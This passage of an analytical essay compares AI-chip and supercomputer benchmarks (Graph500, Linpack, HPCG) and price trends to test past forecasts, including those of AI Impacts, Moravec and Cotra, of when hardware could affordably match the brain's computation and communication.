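| Cerebras | Llama 3.1 8B | 44 GB of SRAM | 1,833 | Willison |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 128 GB of SRAM per rack | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, published by Nvidia |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed in the circuit | 17,000 | Taalas |

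The speeds can't be used to rank the chips, because the models differ in size by a factor of more than 90 and the length of the text also varies. The fastest chip runs one of the smallest models. Taalas reports that HC1 has an area of 815 square millimetres, close to that of an H100, so storing weights in the circuit still takes a lot of silicon. A model with 744 billion weights would need 93 such chips at the same density.

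Bajic says Taalas can turn a new model into hardware in two months, much less than the 15 months Google needed for its first TPU. But the owner has to buy new chips for every new model. Llama 3.1 8B was well behind the leading models when HC1 appeared, as Bajic acknowledged. Users can make small adjustments through a separate set of weights, but a fixed circuit could not run an AI that learns by changing its whole network, as a brain does.

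### Bandwidth in exchange for capacity

Dividing a chip's memory by its bandwidth gives the time it takes to read everything it stores:

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Time to read all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 | 33 milliseconds |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 | 13 milliseconds |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 150 | 3.3 microseconds |
| Cerebras | 44 GB | 21,000 | 2.1 microseconds |

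At AI Impacts' highest estimate of the brain's firing rate, a machine that matched the brain would have to read each synapse's data about twice a second, and Rubin could already read it more than 70 times a second. As with the SRAM-only chip that Davies and colleagues modelled, the machine would need hundreds of thousands of Groq chips and could not use most of their speed. For a machine that only has to keep up with a person, Groq and Cerebras mostly give up scarce memory capacity to get more memory bandwidth, which is already plentiful.

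The extra speed could lower costs if many copies of the same AI shared a chip's weights. But GPUs already share weights among users, and their larger memories can hold more of the separate data each copy needs. Whether SRAM would be cheaper depends on the cost per token at full load, and the published results for Groq, Cerebras and Taalas are mainly about speed. They therefore give little reason to expect communication per dollar to improve as much as arithmetic per dollar has.

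However, chips built for AI change what a forecaster should expect from further specialisation. A Groq 3 chip does 1.2 petaFLOPS at 8-bit precision, about a fifteenth of Rubin's rate, and needs only 8 FLOPs per byte to run at full speed. Custom hardware improved arithmetic far more than communication relative to general-purpose processors, but the Groq chip offers less arithmetic and more bandwidth than a 2026 GPU. The 2015 claim was about generic computers, so a forecaster who starts from GPU prices cannot assume that the larger remaining gain is in arithmetic.

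## Measurements of communication since 2010

In 2015, when AI Impacts estimated the cost of hardware that could match the brain's communication, the Graph 500 was too new to show a trend. More than a decade of further scores now shows how fast communication has improved on real machines and how well it has kept up with arithmetic.

### The record for graph search

The top score rose about 3,000-fold in the two years after the list began in 2010, then levelled off. AI Impacts pointed out that owners were testing existing supercomputers for the first time, and that Sequoia scored lower in June 2012 than it did later. Counting from 2010 would therefore exaggerate the progress, and November 2014 is a fairer starting point.

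| Date | Machine | GTEPS |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Sequoia | 23,751 |
| May 2023 | Fugaku | 137,096 |
| June 2025 | Fugaku | 204,068 |
| November 2025 | 8,192 Nvidia H100 GPUs | 410,000 |

Fugaku, a supercomputer that Fujitsu built for the Japanese research institute RIKEN, topped the Graph500 ranking for the eleventh consecutive time in June 2025 (RIKEN, *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking*, 2025). Five months later, Nvidia doubled the record using H100 GPUs in the cloud company CoreWeave's Dallas data centre. Nvidia's system searched a graph of 2.2 trillion vertices and 35 trillion edges at 410,000 GTEPS (billions of edges traversed per second), so each search took less than a tenth of a second.

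The top graph score therefore rose 17-fold in eleven years. Scores on Linpack, the test behind the TOP500 list of supercomputers, rose faster. Linpack solves a large set of equations using 64-bit (double-precision) numbers, and it reuses each number many times, so it mostly measures arithmetic speed. In November 2014 the top Linpack score was 33.9 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 TFLOPS), from China's Tianhe-2. By TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) it had risen 53-fold to 1,809 petaflops, from El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. At these rates the top Linpack score grows tenfold in a little over six years, and the top graph score in about nine.

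The gap depends heavily on the Dallas run. Up to June 2025 the graph record had risen less than ninefold.

Neither record includes the largest machines that now exist. A Chinese supercomputer called LineShine raised the Linpack record to 2,198 petaflops in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). The November 2026 list had the same top ten and only 27 new systems, the fewest ever, according to TOP500 (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) explains that new hardware is going to AI data centres instead. The two largest of these have computing power equivalent to 2.1 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), or about 260 times the number of GPUs in the Dallas run. A rise in either record partly reflects the size of the machine entered, so the ratio of the two scores on one machine is more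 informative.

### Graph search per unit of arithmetic

AI Impacts divided the Graph 500 score by the Linpack score for each of the top eight machines of 2014. After correcting for unused processor cores, it found a median of 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS. Most of the ratios fell between 1 and 2, which AI Impacts considered consistent enough to project the price of TEPS from the price of FLOPS.

The table below repeats the calculation for newer machines, with graph scores from Graph500, the group that runs the benchmark. The Dallas cluster has no Linpack score, so its double-precision figure assumes that each of its GPUs performs as well as those in Eos, Nvidia's H100 supercomputer. TOP500 lists Eos at 121.4 petaflops, or 36 teraflops per GPU.

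| Machine | GTEPS | Arithmetic (TFLOPS) | GTEPS per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of eight machines, 2014 | | | 1.9 |
| Frontier | 29,655 | 1,303,000 | 0.02 |
| Eos | 39,085 | 121,400 | 0.3 |
| Fugaku | 204,068 | 423,000 | 0.5 |
| Dallas cluster, double precision | 410,000 | 299,000 | 1.4 |
| Dallas cluster, 16-bit peak | 410,000 | 8,200,000 | 0.05 |

At double precision, the Dallas cluster's ratio of graph search speed to arithmetic speed falls within the 2014 range and almost exactly matches Sequoia's. Sequoia's Linpack score in 2014 was about 17 petaflops, so graph search and double-precision arithmetic both rose about 17-fold between the two record holders. Graph search fell behind double-precision arithmetic on most machines, but the Dallas cluster shows that this was not inevitable.

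AI models rarely use double precision, however. An H100 peaks at about 1,000 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, 27 times its Linpack speed, because it has matrix units designed for short numbers. Those units don't speed up a graph search, so the ratio falls to 0.05, nearly 40 times lower than the 2014 median. Real programs reach only part of the 16-bit peak, so the practical difference might be two or three times smaller.

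The gap is wider for even shorter number formats. Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with AMD's GPUs, can do 317 petaflops at double precision, 20,000 at 8 bits and 40,000 at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The 4-bit figure is 126 times the double-precision one. LineShine, which has only CPUs, gains much less. It is 3.6 times as fast on a version of Linpack that allows lower precision.

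Of the machines on these lists, the H100 comes closest to directly testing AI Impacts' expectation. Nvidia customised its GPUs for AI, and arithmetic performance improved far more than graph search performance. But graph search is an unusually severe test of communication. Neural networks can use short number formats to speed up communication, while a graph search program can't shorten its vertex identifiers in the same way, because telling 2.2 trillion vertices apart takes 41 bits.

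The precision at which FLOPS are measured also matters when forecasters use AI Impacts' method of projecting the price of TEPS from the price of FLOPS. If a forecaster measured recent progress at 16 bits but applied the 2014 ratio, which came from double precision, the estimate of TEPS per dollar would be about 27 times too high. The forecast date would then be nearly 6 years too early if hardware improves tenfold every 4 years, and 23 years too early if it improves tenfold every 16 years.

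### A less extreme test

HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) is a benchmark that falls between Linpack and the Graph 500. Like Linpack, it solves a large set of equations, but almost all the coefficients are zero, as in many simulations of physical objects. The machine does only a little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed usually determines the score. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives the scores for June 2026.

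| Machine | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

On Linpack, LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku, which dates from 2020, and El Capitan is four times as fast. On HPCG, they are only 38% and 9% faster than Fugaku, respectively. All three machines leave nearly all their arithmetic capacity unused on HPCG while they wait for data.

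Fugaku achieves more than three times as much HPCG performance per unit of Linpack performance as the other three machines because its designers gave it a better balance of memory and arithmetic. Fujitsu designed both its processor and its network. Custom design can therefore favour communication if the customer wants it to. Buyers of newer supercomputers have mostly paid for arithmetic instead, so slow growth in HPCG scores reflects their priorities as well as the difficulty of moving data.

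### The price of a brain in TEPS

AI Impacts estimated that matching the brain's communication cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour in 2015, and expected that price to fall tenfold every four years. At that rate, the low estimate would reach $100 an hour in about 2022 and the high one in about 2029.

In the Dallas run, each H100 contributed 50 GTEPS, so matching the brain's estimated 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS would take between 360 and 12,800 H100s. The cost depends on whether the project buys or rents the GPUs. AI Impacts' 2015 price left out buildings, staff and software. The group had found a presentation that put the total cost of a large supercomputer at more than five times the hardware price, but suspected that this ratio did not apply to running AI. A rental price includes those other costs and the cloud company's profit, so only the price of owning the hardware is comparable with the 2015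 figure.

In the table, each GPU and its share of the servers and network cost $30,000 to buy or $2 an hour to rent. These are round numbers for illustration, not quoted prices. The table also uses AI Impacts' assumptions that the hardware lasts five years and electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | Sequoia, 2015 | AI Impacts' trend extended to November 2025 | H100s, owned | H100s, rented |
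|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per GTEPS-hour | $0.26 | $0.0005 | $0.014 | $0.04 |
| Brain, low estimate, per hour | $4,700 | $8 | $260 | $720 |
| Brain, high estimate, per hour | $170,000 | $300 | $9,300 | $26,000 |

Given the assumed purchase price, communication became 18 times cheaper in eleven years, or roughly ten times cheaper every nine years. AI Impacts' trend implies a factor of 560 over the same eleven years. If the measured rate continues, the low estimate will reach $100 an hour in about 2029 and the high estimate in about 2043.

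A different price for the H100 would change those dates, but the original trend would still fail even if the GPUs were free. To match the trend, each GPU would have to cost no more than 2.3 cents an hour, including electricity. Japan's TSUBAME4.0, which also uses H100s, drew about 770 watts per GPU in its graph search, including the rest of the server. That much electricity alone costs nearly 4 cents an hour.

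The low estimate has reached $100 an hour if an H100, with its share of the server and network, costs less than about $10,500. The high estimate is much further off, because the electricity alone would cost about $490 an hour. Reaching $100 would require hardware that uses at most a fifth as much energy per edge, and probably far less.

Power use can be compared without knowing hardware prices, although electricity was a small part of Sequoia's cost. Sequoia used 332 watts per GTEPS. If the Dallas cluster used as much power per GPU as TSUBAME4.0, it needed about 15 watts per GTEPS, a 22-fold improvement. Double-precision arithmetic per watt improved about 28-fold between Sequoia and El Capitan. Graph search has thus nearly kept pace with ordinary arithmetic in energy efficiency too. AI Impacts was wrong mainly about how fast either would improve.

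Nvidia says the Dallas run gave three times as much performance per dollar as an entry in the top ten that used about 9,000 nodes (a node is a single server in a cluster). It does not identify the machine or give either price, so the claim is hard to check. Frontier is the nearest match on the June 2025 list, with 9,248 nodes, but the Dallas cluster scored 14 times as much. Its advantage in performance per dollar would therefore be more than threefold unless it cost over four times as much as Frontier.

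### How much of the record is software

The same GPU has produced very different scores:

| H100 machine | Latest list with this score | GPUs | GTEPS per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eos | June 2025 | 3,328 | 12 |
| CoreWeave, Dallas | June 2025 | 4,096 | 31 |
| CoreWeave, Dallas | November 2025 | 8,192 | 50 |

The score per GPU rose more than fourfold without a new chip. It rose even as the number of GPUs grew, although a larger cluster normally spends more of its time on communication between machines. Differences in the network may explain part of the gain over Eos, but Nvidia attributes much of the gain to new software.

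The software uses "active messages" to send less data across the network. A simple program that needs to check a vertex on another node fetches the vertex's data and does the check locally. With active messages, the program instead sends a message to the processor that holds the vertex, and that processor does the check. The messages are smaller than the data would be, and the program can bundle many of them together. Programmers had used this method on CPUs for years, with a few hundred threads (separate strands of a program) sending messages at once. Nvidia's version runs hundreds of thousands of threads on the GPU, which passes the bundles to the network adapter without involving the CPU.

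Fugaku's score also rose without more hardware. An earlier Graph500 list gives it 138,867 GTEPS on 152,064 nodes, and by June 2025 its score was 47% higher on the same number of nodes.

This affects the 2015 question in two ways. A chip's TEPS score in its first year may be several times lower than the score it can eventually reach, so comparing a new custom chip with a well-tuned GPU would understate the custom chip's performance. A forecaster also cannot use the Dallas record to estimate how fast communication hardware improves, because years of possible gains came at once when someone rewrote the program.

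### Edges that the machine never looks at

The Graph 500 counts every edge in the part of the graph that a search reaches, whether or not the machine examined it. Programmers take advantage of this by changing the direction of the search partway through. At first, the program follows links outwards from the few vertices it has visited. Once it has visited most of the graph, it can instead go through the unvisited vertices, checking each one's neighbours only until it finds one that the search has already reached. The program never examines the vertex's remaining edges, but they still count. Several programs on the list have "diropt" in their names, for this "direction optimisation".

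The best score for a single node suggests how much this helps. A server at Hunan University reached 1,845 GTEPS on the smallest official graph. Reading four bytes for every edge at that rate would require a memory bandwidth of 7.4 terabytes per second, more than twice that of an H100. The server's ordinary Xeon CPUs cannot read memory nearly that fast, so it must have skipped most of the edges, kept much of the graph in its caches, or both.

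The Dallas run must have reduced traffic in similar ways. If its GPUs had the same 400-gigabit network links as those in Eos, each could send only 50 gigabytes in the second it took to traverse 50 billion edges, or one byte per edge. Identifying a vertex takes more than five bytes.

A machine that imitated a brain could not skip in this way. A neuron responds to the combined effect of the spikes it receives, so the machine has to deliver all of them, and a computer with the brain's TEPS score might be too slow to do the brain's work. But the machine could reduce traffic in another way. When a neuron fires, one message to each chip can serve all of its synapses there, even if there are thousands. Nobody has measured which effect is larger on the machines in these lists, so the prices based on TEPS could be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

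Small graphs also distort the comparison with the brain, which has 180 to 320 trillion synapses. Ten servers like Hunan's would match the low estimate for the brain on score alone, but Hunan's server searched a graph with about a billion edges. The Dallas graph has 35 trillion edges, which is still five to nine times too few. Fugaku's largest graph comes closest, with about 140 trillion.

Efficiency drops as the graph grows. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks machines by TEPS per watt. Of two listed servers that a Chinese group built around Nvidia's V100 GPU, one reached 2.1 GTEPS per watt on the smallest official graph, and the other reached 0.68 on a graph 16 times as large. A forecast based on prices for the smallest graphs would therefore greatly underestimate the price of brain-like communication.

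The power figures need caution because owners seem to measure different things. Hunan University reported 83 watts for a server with 64 cores and about three terabytes of memory, while another group reported 510 watts for a 56-core Xeon server with a sixth of the memory. For TSUBAME4.0, the June 2025 list gives 885 kilowatts and the November energy list gives 394, for the same score. At the higher figure, TSUBAME4.0's electricity per GPU would cost more than twice as much as in the calculation above.

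### Machines built to search graphs

If custom hardware could speed up communication as much as it speeds up arithmetic, machines designed for graphs should dominate these lists. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, sought a gain on that scale in 2017, when it started a programme called HIVE to make graph processing a thousand times as efficient. Intel designed a chip for the programme, but the November 2025 energy list has no entry for it, so there is no result on this benchmark to compare with DARPA's target.

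Another machine for graphs, Lucata's Pathfinder, does appear. When a thread needs distant data, Pathfinder moves the thread to the processor next to that data, whereas most processors fetch the data. This should suit a search that jumps unpredictably around memory. The table compares Pathfinder with other machines on graphs of at least a billion vertices.

| Machine | Main hardware | Nodes | Billion vertices | GTEPS | Million TEPS per watt |
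|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe prototype | 64-core CPU | 1 | 1.1 | 1,055 | 6,320 |
| ENIAD, University of Pennsylvania | FPGA | 1 | 1.1 | 436 | 2,057 |
| Chinese server | V100 GPU | 1 | 1.1 | 163 | 678 |
| TSUBAME4.0 | H100 GPUs | 128 | 2.1 | 5,362 | 13.6 |
| Lucata Pathfinder-I | Lucata's own design | 32 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.47 |
| Pathfinder at Georgia Tech | Lucata's own design | 32 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.35 |

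On graphs of the same size, the V100 server did about 500 times as much work per watt as Georgia Tech's Pathfinder. Much of that gap arises because the V100 server is a single node with no network delays, while Pathfinder used 32 nodes. TSUBAME4.0 is a fairer comparison because it has 128 nodes, and it was still about nine times as efficient as Lucata's best entry. It would be four times as efficient if the higher figure for its power were used.

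Pathfinder's poor results may be due more to Lucata's limited resources than to its idea. Lucata is a small company selling to a few laboratories, so it has far less revenue than Nvidia to spend on the latest manufacturing and stacked memory. The machine might also do better on graph problems where fewer edges can be skipped.

ENIAD is better evidence for custom hardware. Its FPGA did three times as much work per watt as the V100 server on a graph of the same size. If performance per dollar also tripled, a forecast date would move about two years earlier at the fast rate of hardware progress and nearly eight years earlier at the slow rate. An ASIC with the same design would probably do better than the FPGA.

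The Tianhe prototype, however, is reported to be three times as efficient as ENIAD, and it is a programmable CPU with carefully written software. Its owners have four results on this energy list, apparently from the same type of node, and their two programs for the larger graph differ by 44% in efficiency. The V100 server might also have run much faster with software as refined as the Dallas cluster's. The H100's result improved fourfold between lists without any change to the chip. That gain is larger than ENIAD's threefold lead over the V100, so the lead may be due as much to ENIAD's software as to its hardware.

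## Price series, expert judgement and the record of the forecasts

If the 2015 claim is right, forecasts based on the price of generic computers will give dates that are too late. For arithmetic, we can check this against prices since then. Forecasters who assumed that hardware would keep improving at the fast pace of the late twentieth century were roughly right, but only because AI chips stayed close to that pace after general processors had slowed. Those who assumed the slower pace of the 2010s gave dates that were too late, some by decades. The check covers only the price of a stated number of operations per second, since nobody knows how many the brain needs.

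### What each forecast priced

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina makes about ten million such detections a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions a second. In 1998 he expected a general-purpose computer of that speed to cost $1,000 in the 2020s. He noted that such a machine may use ten or more times the resources of a specialised one, but he did not adjust his date for this. At the pace he saw in the late 1990s, a doubling every year, a tenfold saving would bring the date forward by a little over three years.

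Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 FLOPS comes from similar comparisons. According to *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, he cited Moravec's figure, a study of hearing that implies 10^17 FLOPS, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum that implies 10^15. AI Impacts explains that the much higher figures in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report are for emulating the brain's physical workings at the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible.

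In 2015 AI Impacts put prices on Kurzweil's estimates and on Sandberg and Bostrom's, then projected those prices forward, assuming they would fall tenfold every four years. Computation matching Kurzweil's estimate for the brain cost $1,000 an hour, so at that rate it would take four years to reach $100 an hour. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project in 2015 and 2016, gives the dates that followed from Sandberg and Bostrom's figures.

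| Forecast | Estimate for the brain | Assumed progress in hardware | Date | Allowance for custom chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second | Doubles about every year | 2020s, at $1,000 | None |
| AI Impacts, 2015, with Kurzweil's estimate | 10^16 FLOPS | Tenfold every 4 years | 2019, at $100 an hour | None |
| AI Impacts, 2015, with Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates | 10^18 to 10^25 FLOPS | Tenfold every 4 years | 2027 to 2055, at $100 an hour | None |
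| AI Impacts, 2017 | 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOPS | Tenfold every 4 to 16 years | 2003 to 2058, at $100 an hour | None, though its price range fits a list that includes a TPU |
| Cotra, 2020 | Used to estimate the computation for training | Price halves every 2.5 years | 2050 (median) | Sixfold |

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train an AI powerful enough to transform the economy, while the other forecasters priced a machine to run one. But her estimates of the training computation still started from the number of operations the brain performs each second.

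### Series that count different things

AI Impacts took its slower growth rate from graphics chips. Its *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) reported that the price of the cheapest 32-bit FLOPS was falling about tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with tenfold every four years over the previous quarter-century.

For each quarter since 2023, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides the total performance of the AI chips sold by their total cost in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second by the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, or tenfold every 5.8 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.5 to 7.5 years.

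The series counts an operation on 16-bit numbers as 16 bit-operations. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so the series leaves out part of the gain from shorter number formats. Dividing the value for the end of 2025 by 16 gives 88 billion 16-bit FLOPS per dollar. Dividing it by 32 would not give the 32-bit figure, because the matrix units on these chips reach their peak speed only with shorter numbers.

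Twelve quarters is also a short record. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the first six quarters would have expected a tenfold improvement to take 40 years.

The table shows how much the choice of price series matters when the target is fixed. The target is 3.4 × 10^17 FLOPS, the top of the 2017 estimate for the brain, at AI Impacts' threshold of $2.6 million, or about 130 billion FLOPS per dollar. The first five rows are based on prices that AI Impacts listed for different kinds of machine and an assumed tenfold improvement in FLOPS per dollar every 10 to 16 years from 2017.

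| Hardware | Billion FLOPS per dollar | Date when the target is affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers, measured speed | 0.34 | 2043 to 2058 |
| Google's TPU, rating unclear | 1.05 | 2038 to 2050 |
| CPUs, measured speed | 1.4 | 2037 to 2048 |
| GPUs, 32-bit peak, higher price | 3.3 | 2033 to 2042 |
| GPUs, 32-bit peak, lowest price | 33 | 2023 to 2026 |
| Average AI chip, 16-bit peak, end of 2025 | 88 | End of 2026 |
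| Google's TPU v6e at Google's own cost, 16-bit peak | 225 | Already affordable in 2024 |

Every row uses the same brain estimate and budget, but the dates range from 2023 to 2058. Some of the spread comes from comparing peak ratings with measured speeds. AI Impacts also warned that the lowest GPU price was too low and that its CPU prices were unreliable because versions of the speed test gave results that differed by a factor of five.

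The TPU appears near both ends of the table. In AI Impacts' list, a FLOPS on Google's TPU cost 3 to 32 times as much as one on a GPU. In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e does 2.5 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, the best GPU in the series. Newer TPU designs explain little of this reversal, because GPUs improved too. The older figure came from Google's cloud service, so it probably included the service's profit. Epoch AI uses what Google pays to have TPUs made but what customers pay Nvidia for GPUs, and it acknowledges that this favours Google. If a GB300 costs Nvidia less than 40% of its price to make, Nvidia's margin is enough to explain the TPU's 2.5-fold lead.

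The right price depends on who is using the chips. A company that designs its own chips avoids Nvidia's margin but has to pay for a design team, so for that company s could be about 2.5. An outside buyer would get an advantage closer to the 1.2- to 1.5-fold that SemiAnalysis measured for Ironwood.

Even current prices are hard to establish. AI Impacts put the lowest price in April 2015 at about $3 per GFLOPS (a billion FLOPS), but its *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018) notes that records from 2015 and earlier imply much lower prices. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 47 forecasters answered *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018), a question about a price in the same year they answered. Their median was $26.50, and the site eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

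### How the dates turned out

At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 88 trillion 16-bit operations a second, close to Moravec's target of 100 trillion for that price. His date of the 2020s therefore looks about right, though the figure leaves out the rest of the server and data-centre chips are sold only whole. On AI Impacts' list, $1,000 spent on CPUs bought only 1.4 trillion FLOPS, and at their slower pace of improvement CPUs would reach Moravec's target between about 2036 and 2047. Moravec himself had lost some confidence in his date by 2009. According to Muehlhauser, he said that year that a brain-equivalent machine for $1,000 was still 20 to 30 years away.

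The dates that AI Impacts calculated in 2015 also held up well for AI chips:

- Kurzweil's 10^16 FLOPS was due in 2019. By the GPU prices on AI Impacts' list, it cost between $300,000 and $3 million in about 2017, so it reached the threshold around then or earlier.
- The lowest of Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates, 10^18 FLOPS, was due in 2027. At the end of 2025 it cost about $11 million in AI chips. At 49% a year it will reach $2.6 million in 2029.

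A forecaster who started from the same 2015 prices but used the slower trend would have put the second date between 2045 and 2063. AI Impacts warned of this error, most of which came from the growth rate. The price of a FLOPS fell about 230-fold between AI Impacts' 2015 figure and the average AI chip of late 2025, or tenfold every four and a half years. According to Dally's breakdown, little of the improvement in AI chips came from manufacturing.

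The 2015 starting price was too high, which makes the later fall look steeper than it was. If the true price was a tenth of that figure, FLOPS became 23 times cheaper, which is a tenfold drop only every eight years. The result also compares 16-bit FLOPS with 32-bit ones, and 16-bit numbers might not be precise enough for an emulation of the brain's cells.

The forecast for communication erred in the other direction. It was too early, because TEPS became cheaper much more slowly than AI Impacts had assumed. The 2015 forecasts all assumed generic hardware and the same growth rate, and those for arithmetic were nearly right. This difference fits the expectation that custom hardware would speed up arithmetic more than communication.

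The post *On AI and Compute* assumed that the cost of AI projects would halve roughly every four years, a figure taken from AI Impacts' trend for general hardware. In the comments, its writer conceded that this had probably been a mistake, because AI chips would improve faster while designers made the easy gains. In Epoch AI's later series, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

### The conversion from TEPS to FLOPS

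The target in the table above has a flaw of its own, because AI Impacts converted it from TEPS. The conversion used the ratio of FLOPS to TEPS in supercomputers of 2014, about 500. Call that ratio q:

brain FLOPS = brain TEPS × q

The hardware in the forecast also has a ratio, q′, so its FLOPS per dollar equal its TEPS per dollar times q′. Let b be the TEPS per dollar at which a brain is affordable and c what today's hardware delivers. The date is then

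T = ln(b × q / (c × q′)) / ln(R)

If q and q′ are equal, they cancel, and converting from TEPS changes only the growth rate, so the forecaster could have kept using TEPS. If they differ, the date is wrong by ln(q / q′) / ln(R) years.

Specialised chips have improved arithmetic more than communication. The H100 cluster that set the Graph 500 record in 2025 has about 20,000 16-bit FLOPS for each TEPS, 38 times the 2014 ratio. If communication limits a brain-like machine, a forecast that compares a brain estimate based on the old ratio with the price of these chips gives a date about nine years too early at Epoch AI's growth rate. Correcting for this moves the date from the end of 2026 to about 2036, or later if communication keeps improving more slowly than arithmetic.

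Using the new ratio for the brain instead would raise the estimate to between 4 × 10^17 and 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPS, although nothing about the brain has changed. A forecaster who then compared this higher estimate with general-purpose hardware would make the opposite error and predict too late a date.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, used four methods to estimate the brain's computing power and consulted more than 30 experts. One of the methods also starts from communication, and he tried it in two ways. Comparing the brain with Nvidia's V100 GPU gave about 10^14 FLOPS. Converting TEPS to FLOPS with the ratio for supercomputers gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17. This range is almost the same as AI Impacts', but it uses the same inputs, so it is not independent support.

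The two results differ by a factor of 100 to 3,000. The H100 does more arithmetic for each unit of communication (a higher ratio of FLOPS to TEPS), so the comparison with it should give the higher estimate of the brain's computing power, but it gives the lower one. This is probably because the GPU comparison counts regular reads from the GPU's own memory, while the other counts scattered fetches across a supercomputer's network. An estimate that depends this much on the choice of machine is weak evidence about computation, and Carlsmith treated both results as extremely preliminary.

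He gave more weight to his other methods, and concluded that 10^15 FLOPS was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. An H100 provides about that much at 16-bit precision, and at the end of 2025 that much computing power cost about $11,000 on average. On that estimate, human-level computation became affordable years ago, and no plausible value of s changes the date.

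### Cotra's allowance for specialised chips

Unlike the earlier forecasters, Cotra estimated s. She expected chips specialised for deep learning to bring a one-time sixfold improvement, approximately, within five to ten years. Hadshar quotes her reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post co-written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Replacing 16-bit numbers with 8-bit ones would give a factor of about two. Designers could gain another factor of about three by keeping more memory next to the arithmetic units, which would reduce the cost of communication. She put that at 70 to 80% of the cost of a GPU.

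This seems to reverse what AI Impacts expected, because the larger factor comes from communication. But Cotra expected custom chips to do more arithmetic for each piece of data they moved, and did not assume they would move data much faster. The extra arithmetic helps a program only if it reuses its data.

The factor of three also looks optimistic. If communication is 70 to 80% of the cost and falls until it equals the cost of arithmetic, the total falls by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5. Reaching three would take a 6- to 21-fold cut in communication costs.

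Her starting price turned out to matter more than this allowance. In 2022 Cotra made three corrections to it:

- The A100, which came out just after her report, was two to three times as powerful per dollar as the V100 she had used.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had assumed.
- Programmers were using about half of a chip's peak speed, up from a third.

Together these corrections multiply to between 6 and 13.5, at least as large as the sixfold gain she expected from specialisation. With prices halving every 2.5 years, they equal about six to nine years of progress. The A100 was more specialised than the V100, so part of the gain she was predicting had already occurred. In the same update she moved her median date from 2050 to 2040, though changes to other inputs also contributed.

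### What the tournament forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. About 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, answered its question about the lowest price of a GFLOPS on a "widely-used processor" in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The wording favours generic hardware, so their answers are mainly forecasts about ordinary chips.

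| | Superforecasters' median | Cotra in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations that a dollar buys | 7 × 10^17 (in 2024) | 3.8 × 10^18 (in 2025) |
| Years for the price to halve | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Years for a tenfold improvement | 14 | 8 |

Hadshar found that real hardware had overtaken both price forecasts by 2023 and lay outside the superforecasters' 90% confidence interval. Epoch AI's newer data, however, roughly match Cotra's forecast. The average AI chip of late 2025, running at half its 16-bit peak for three years, does about 4.1 × 10^18 operations per dollar, close to her figure. This calculation leaves out the cost of servers and electricity, so her figure may be a little high. The superforecasters' figure is too low by a factor of about six.

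Most of that error had ordinary causes. The question asked for the retail price at release, while Cotra assumed the discounts that large buyers get, and Hadshar thinks this explains most of the gap between the two forecasts. Some forecasters also relied on old data. One team, quoted by Hadshar, admitted that five of its eight members had used faulty figures and that many had consulted only an outdated Wikipedia table. Even the updated table left out Nvidia's AI chips, such as the H100. As a result, their predictions for 2024 were worse than the prices buyers were already paying. The forecasters made this error by looking up the wrong kind of chip, which did not require misjudging the future of custom hardware.

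One team did consider communication. It suggested that FLOPS might stop rising and better memory would then become the main source of improvement, so forecasters would need a different measure.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model, the chance that someone could afford the necessary training by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved to about 2090. This was mainly because the superforecasters expected hardware prices to fall more slowly and spending on AI training to grow much more slowly. The difference in spending had the larger effect.

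### How large a further speedup people expect

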